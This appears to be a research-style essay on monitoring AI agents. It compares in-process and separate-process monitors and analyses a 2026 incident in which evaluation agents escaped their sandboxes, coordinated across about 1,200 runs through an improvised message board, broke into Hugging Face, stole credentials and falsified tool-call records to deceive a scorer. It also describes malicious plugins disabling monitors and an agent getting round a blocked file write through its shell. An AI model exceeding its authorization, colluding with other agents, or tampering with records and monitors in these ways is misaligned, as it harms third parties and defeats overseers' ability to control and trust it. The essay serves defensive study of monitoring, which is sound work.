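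Running each plugin in its own process would solve much of the attribution problem. If the mail plugin had its own process, the kernel would record its connections under that process, and the gateway could give it only the mail login. Each plugin would also need restricted permissions, because a process running under the same user account may still be able to read or change the monitor's files. OpenClaw's native plugins don't run this way. The closest existing examples are MCP servers and PRISM's optional helpers, which scan text, check tool requests and watch important files from outside the gateway.

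A remote worker, such as OpenClaw's cloud worker, separates the agent's work from its records. According to OpenClaw, the worker can call only a fixed list of gateway functions, and its credentials expire after ten minutes. Because the full transcript stays on the gateway, an attacker who takes over the worker can't rewrite the earlier conversation, but they could still send back false results. A malicious plugin in the gateway would be on the same machine as the only complete copy of the transcript.

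Li and colleagues rate hooks much higher than this table does, calling them tamper-proof and impossible to bypass, because they ask whether the model's input can override the check. That is a reasonable test for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which a separate piece of code does resist better than a rule in the prompt. The rating does not hold when the attacker is a plugin in the same process. Even against the model, a hook protects only the routes it covers. In one of their experiments, an agent's file tool rejected a write, and the agent then wrote the file through its shell.

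*Kairos* (2026) describes a stricter design in which an isolated agent can exchange data with the outside only through a monitor on the host. The monitor checks every event in both directions, whether or not the agent has declared it as a tool call. An email from the invoice assistant's mail plugin would go through this check even if the plugin's own code sent it unprompted. The monitor can hold the email and refuse it, which limits the damage without identifying the plugin. But the monitor still can't access the agent's full context, so it has to notify the agent of each refusal so that the agent doesn't continue as if the email had been sent.

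### Why keep a monitor in the process?

The argument for keeping the monitor in the gateway is that it has the most context there and can act in time. PRISM uses ten hooks that span the process from receiving a message to sending a reply. It can check a tool call before the runtime executes it, clean up a suspicious result before the runtime stores it, and search outgoing messages for passwords.

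PRISM also combines weak warning signs into a risk score that fades over time. An odd phrase in an email may mean nothing, but it raises the score. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the prompt, then blocks risky tools, and finally prevents the agent from starting other agents. A host monitor that records only files and connections can't build such a score because it doesn't record the text.

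Context can also determine whether an action is allowed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places its monitor at the point where the agent calls a tool. The monitor uses information about which model call produced a message and which approvals apply to it, so a rule could allow the invoice assistant's email if the user approved it and block an identical email that resulted from instructions on a web page.

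For an operator who installs a few well-reviewed plugins, these advantages may outweigh the danger of a malicious one. A prompt injection can arrive in any email, but a malicious plugin has to be installed first. It also doesn't matter much that the monitor shares a process with plugins if an attack works only through text.

The published evidence for PRISM is preliminary. Li tested it on 110 handwritten cases, 60 attacks and 50 harmless. The basic text filter correctly classified only 15 of the 30 cases it received. Adding a simulated language model raised the figure to 26, but the model's answers were written into the test cases, so this shows only that the parts work together. A helper that runs outside the gateway process and checks tool requests against fixed rules got all 33 of its cases right, but applying clear rules to prepared requests is easier than judging text.

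Li also assumes that the gateway process remains intact. PRISM's results therefore can't answer the objection that a malicious plugin could disable it.

### A test with a malicious plugin

Researchers could measure the value of separation by running the same plugin against the same monitor in different layouts. The plugin would perform a useful job, such as sending invoices, and also try to read another plugin's login, send out prepared data and alter the logs. The researchers would need at least three versions:

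- The plugin and the monitor share the gateway process.
- The monitor runs elsewhere but gets its information from inside the gateway, as ClawKeeper's watcher does.
- The plugin has its own process and restricted permissions, and the monitor gets its information from outside that process.

A recorder outside the test machine would show what really happened. The researchers should also run a harmless copy of the plugin, so they can set the monitor to the same false-alarm rate each time. For every detected action, they should check whether the monitor named the right plugin.

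Each version needs two rounds. In one, the plugin misbehaves but leaves the monitor alone. In the other, it also tries to disable or deceive the monitor. Let A₀ and A₁ be the detection rates in a shared process without and with this interference, and let B₀ and B₁ be the corresponding rates with separate processes. The protection that separation adds is

P = (A₀ − A₁) − (B₀ − B₁)

Suppose the shared monitor detects 80% of harmful actions without interference from the plugin and 20% with it. The separate monitor detects 75% without interference, because it has less context, and 70% with it. Interference lowers detection by 60 percentage points for the shared monitor and 5 for the separate one, so P is 60 − 5, or 55 points. Having less context lowers the separate monitor's detection by 80 − 75, or 5 points.

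With these invented figures, separation would detect more harm if plugins interfered with the monitor in more than about 9% of attacks, since 5 divided by 55 is roughly 0.09. If interference rarely worked in the test, the shared monitor would be the better choice because of its extra context. Testing the version modeled on ClawKeeper would show whether moving the monitor is enough. If interference weakened that version as much as the shared monitor, developers would also have to separate the source of its information.

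## Whether wider monitoring leads to harm being stopped

Even a well-placed, tamper-resistant monitor prevents harm only if a person or program acts on its alerts in time. Recording more of the machine may reveal more attacks, but it may also produce more alerts than anyone can read.

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through a shared service that supplied software packages.

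The two detailed accounts of the incident are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, so the record of what its monitors and staff did comes almost entirely from the company.

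### What staff knew and when

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI observed an agent using an improvised message board on the shared service, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
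| July 4–5 | Heavy use by the agents took the service down; after an alert, responders found that an intruder had administrator rights over it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked known routes and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI describes no alert to its staff in this period |
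| July 19 | The security tool reported unusual account activity connected with the service | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another service. By then, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server in the company's records.

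No monitor at OpenAI stopped the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems.

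### Missing records and unused alerts

OpenAI's monitoring had a gap because its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs. The agents' reasoning was recorded, and much of it was frank. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But OpenAI does not describe any monitor raising an alert about such reasoning at the time.

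The events of late May and June 27 are different, because staff had the important facts. By June 27, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents were exchanging messages through the service and using it to move through the network. Another sensor would have added little to what they knew.

The response on July 5 falls between these cases. OpenAI reacted forcefully to the compromised service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the software and restarted the evaluations. A single incident record with the observations from May and June might have shown them that the agents' behavior was also a problem.

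The chance of stopping an attack can be written as a product:

P(stop) = P(alert) × P(escalation | alert) × P(in time | escalation)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor raises an alert for 60% of attacks, staff escalate 25% of those alerts, and 80% of the escalations come soon enough. The operator then stops 12% of attacks. Better sensors that raise alerts for 90% of attacks would increase this to 18%, while escalating 75% of alerts with the original sensors would increase it to 36%. OpenAI's record before July resembles the original case, in which staff have alerts but don't escalate most of them, more than a case in which nobody has any evidence.

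The incident still supports monitoring more than the sandbox. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from network and account activity in the wider research environment. Küsters similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the first signs staff could act on came from infrastructure records rather than the agents' reasoning. However, he wrote before OpenAI's technical report and treats the lack of alerts from chain-of-thought monitoring as a failure to detect. OpenAI's later account suggests that much of the problem was gaps in what was monitored.

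### Coordination across runs

About 1,200 agents used the second message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

A monitor that examines one run at a time can miss much of a breach. The Cloud Security Alliance says that installing a package, looking up a credential and making an outside request can each look ordinary, and that the breach is visible only when the steps are viewed in sequence. At OpenAI, the sequence was also spread over many runs. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could then use them. A monitor of a later run would record a successful login but not where the credentials came from, unless it also read the message.

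Some agents also directed others. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Someone reading only one of those nine transcripts might notice a suspicious request, but not that hundreds of agents were working on the same project.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and could not tell how sophisticated the coordination was. OpenAI then gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This let them match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and work out how the projects developed. In a sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one.

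The shared service held more direct evidence, as 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there within three hours of the first. A monitor could have counted how many runs were leaving entries that other runs read. That count alone would raise false alarms, because a package store normally keeps copies of software for many runs to download. A better rule would flag entries that match no real package.

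Even with such a rule, a monitor needs a way to match each entry to a run. Before the rebuild, many runs shared a login for the service, so no one could tell from the login which agent had posted a message. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. Giving each run its own identity and recording accurate times would make joined records far more useful and would require no new sensors.

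### Attempts to alter tool records

The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, so some developed ways to make a tool call appear to do one thing while it did another.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of altered tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These cases were small tests and easy to recognize. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed one word, but the transcript showed a different word. They found no sign that agents had deleted or rewritten earlier entries, though they couldn't rule it out.

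This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. Wijk and colleagues found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's monitors may use a different log, or the company may be describing different attempts, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues explain the discrepancy.

A monitor can still catch this kind of tampering, because the agents had to prepare each alteration through actions that appeared in the transcript, and they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the investigators' first search for deception missed the altered calls. They found the calls after examining that search's results further and searching specifically for tampering.

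Comparing the transcript with a separate record of system activity would be another check, but only if the agents could not reach the recorder. Some of these agents had taken control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so they could have reached a recorder inside that machine too.

### OpenAI's retrospective tests

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that auto-review, the second model that checks requests for extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested.

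Both claims are plausible. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were exceeding their instructions, and there were hundreds of them. If a monitor had caught only 1% of the 1,200 agents on the message board, it would still have raised about 12 alerts.

But these are the company's own tests of a known incident. OpenAI says that hindsight has helped its reviews recognize the kinds of behavior involved, which could make a monitor look better on this incident than on the next one. It does not say how many runs the auto-review test included. It also does not give a false-alarm rate for either test, so a reader can't tell how many harmless research runs would have triggered the same page. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

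The result may also depend on the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote long, revealing reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much warning the same monitor would give with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is less informative.

A page is only an alert, and staff who received an alert on June 27 let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's first claim therefore depends on whether the security team would have understood the page and stopped the runs.

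### Promised sensors and response times

OpenAI has announced changes to both the monitoring and the response:

- New sensors on host machines will look for unusual behavior and attempts to gain extra privileges. A common standard will cover monitoring of accounts, networks and the systems that manage the machines.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring now covers training and evaluation runs of frontier models as well as internal coding. The goal is to include every workload in which a model has tools.
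- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour.
- If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building tools to stop whole groups of runs, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

The fourth change probably matters most, because under the new rule staff must justify letting an evaluation continue, whereas on June 27 they apparently needed a reason to stop it.

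The events of July 19 suggest what a faster response could achieve. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents were stealing credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. By 16:48, an agent had created a new administrator account. If staff had paused the right runs within an hour of the alert, they would have acted before the credential theft and the creation of the account.

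An hour would have been too slow on July 11. A Hugging Face server first returned confidential information to an agent at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, live credentials from Hugging Face's systems were on the message board. OpenAI allows more time than that for the notification alone. To prevent that loss, staff would have had to respond to the earlier warning signs, or software would have had to stop the run without waiting for staff.

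In late August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training and was still delaying its largest planned run while it strengthened its controls. The next month, OpenAI reported the case that *Tracekit Box* cites, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already warned that better security controls alone would not prevent further incidents.

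### A thousand false alarms

A rule to pause whenever staff are unsure works only if serious alerts are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are true. If each alert takes five minutes to examine, staff spend about 84 hours finding nine harmful calls. Küsters raises this objection to chain-of-thought monitoring in particular. Recognizing misbehavior afterwards in one transcript is much easier than picking it out from millions as they arrive.

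Combining two signals can greatly change the result. Suppose a second monitor is equally accurate but uses different evidence, such as system activity on the host. The table shows what happens if the operator requires both monitors to flag a call, or accepts an alert from either one. In every row with two monitors, the chance that one misses a harmful call does not depend on whether the other misses it.

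| Rule | Harmful calls flagged, of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag; false alarms independent | 8.1 on average | About 1 | 89% |
| Both must flag; second monitor repeats 20% of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 on average | About 200 | 4% |
| Either may flag; false alarms independent | 9.9 on average | About 2,000 | 0.5% |

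Requiring agreement removes almost all the false alarms, at the cost of missing about one more harmful call. But this works only if the monitors make different mistakes. Let n be the number of harmless calls, f the first monitor's false-alarm rate, and c the share of its false alarms that the second monitor repeats. The number of false alerts that remain is

F = n × f × c

If the monitors are independent, c is 0.001 and F is about 1, but F rises to about 200 if c is 0.2. A harmless debugging job that reads an access key could easily set off both a runtime rule about secrets and a host rule about secret files, because both rules check for nearly the same thing. Checking whether the user had requested the job would add more information than checking a second time for access to secrets.

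Monitors can also share blind spots. Accepting an alert from either monitor raises the number of harmful calls flagged from 9 to 9.9 only if the second catches most of what the first misses. Two monitors that read the same falsified transcript may both miss the attack, as may two that use the same language model. Wijk and colleagues analyzed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents also ran on. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have detected them.

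Results from two other systems suggest how realistic the 0.1% rate is. In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, auto-review denied seven of 10,000 actions, or 700 per million. Some of those denials may have been correct, but paging a security team 700 times would be a heavy load. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 32 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 9% of runs.

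The base-rate problem is less severe for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked for days through one service. A monitor that grouped alerts by service could have presented the harmful actions as one large incident. The problem is worse for a personal assistant that makes a single harmful call, such as sending a customer list to the wrong address.

### Cost and privacy

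Recording system activity slows the machine only a little, as tests of AgentLoupe showed, but interpreting the records can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. Their investigation was exploratory, and they searched very long transcripts a dozen times or more. A routine monitor could read each transcript once with a cheaper model, but the total cost could still be high because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

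Reviewing false alerts would also take a lot of staff time in an ordinary company. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 13 million events in Elastic's two-month record would produce over 200 false alerts a day.

The privacy risk depends on whose machine the operator records. A research cluster contains mostly the company's own work, but a personal computer also holds private messages, medical documents and other people's data, most of it unrelated to the agent. Concern for employees' privacy was one reason Elastic did not collect prompts. The combined log would also be valuable to an attacker, since prompts and tool results can contain passwords.

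An operator can reduce this exposure by recording only basic facts about most programs, such as which files they open, and saving readable text only from the agent. Short retention periods would also help, though they could erase evidence of a delayed attack. The operator can also analyze the records locally, as Hugging Face did after the break-in, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. It used an openly available model on machines it controlled, which kept sensitive data in-house and avoided the refusals that commercial models gave when asked to study the attack.

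These costs seem easy to justify for a laboratory testing agents that can break into other companies. For the invoice assistant, recording only the gateway, the project folder and the programs that use the folder's files may make more sense than recording everything on the computer.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could start by publishing the false-alarm results missing from its retrospective test. It would run the same monitor, with the same settings, on ordinary research runs from May to July and report false alarms per million tool calls and pages per day. The test should also include harmful runs that nobody had used to improve the monitor. Otherwise, it would mainly measure how well the monitor recognizes an attack its developers have already studied.

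Live drills would be needed to measure the response. An independent team would hide staged attacks among normal work, without telling the responders when to expect them. It would assign each attack at random to one of three arrangements:

- The monitor reads each run's transcript separately.
- The monitor also receives records from shared services and can connect different runs.
- The monitor receives all of this plus system activity from the host.

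Each arrangement would have the same limit on alerts, say 20 a day, because a monitor can always catch more attacks by raising more alerts. Some attacks should divide the work among several agents so that each part looks harmless, and some should include falsified tool records. The team would measure how often the monitor raised an alert, how often staff escalated it, and how much harm the agents could have done before somebody stopped them. If one arrangement stopped 50% of attacks and another 80%, the team would need about 40 attacks per arrangement to detect the difference reliably.

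Outside investigators would need more access than Wijk and colleagues had. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

The wider records would be worth much of their cost if they led staff to stop more attacks with the same number of alerts. If they produced more correct alerts but staff stopped no more attacks, as happened after June 27, operators would do better to spend the money on people who can interpret an alert and have the authority to stop a run.
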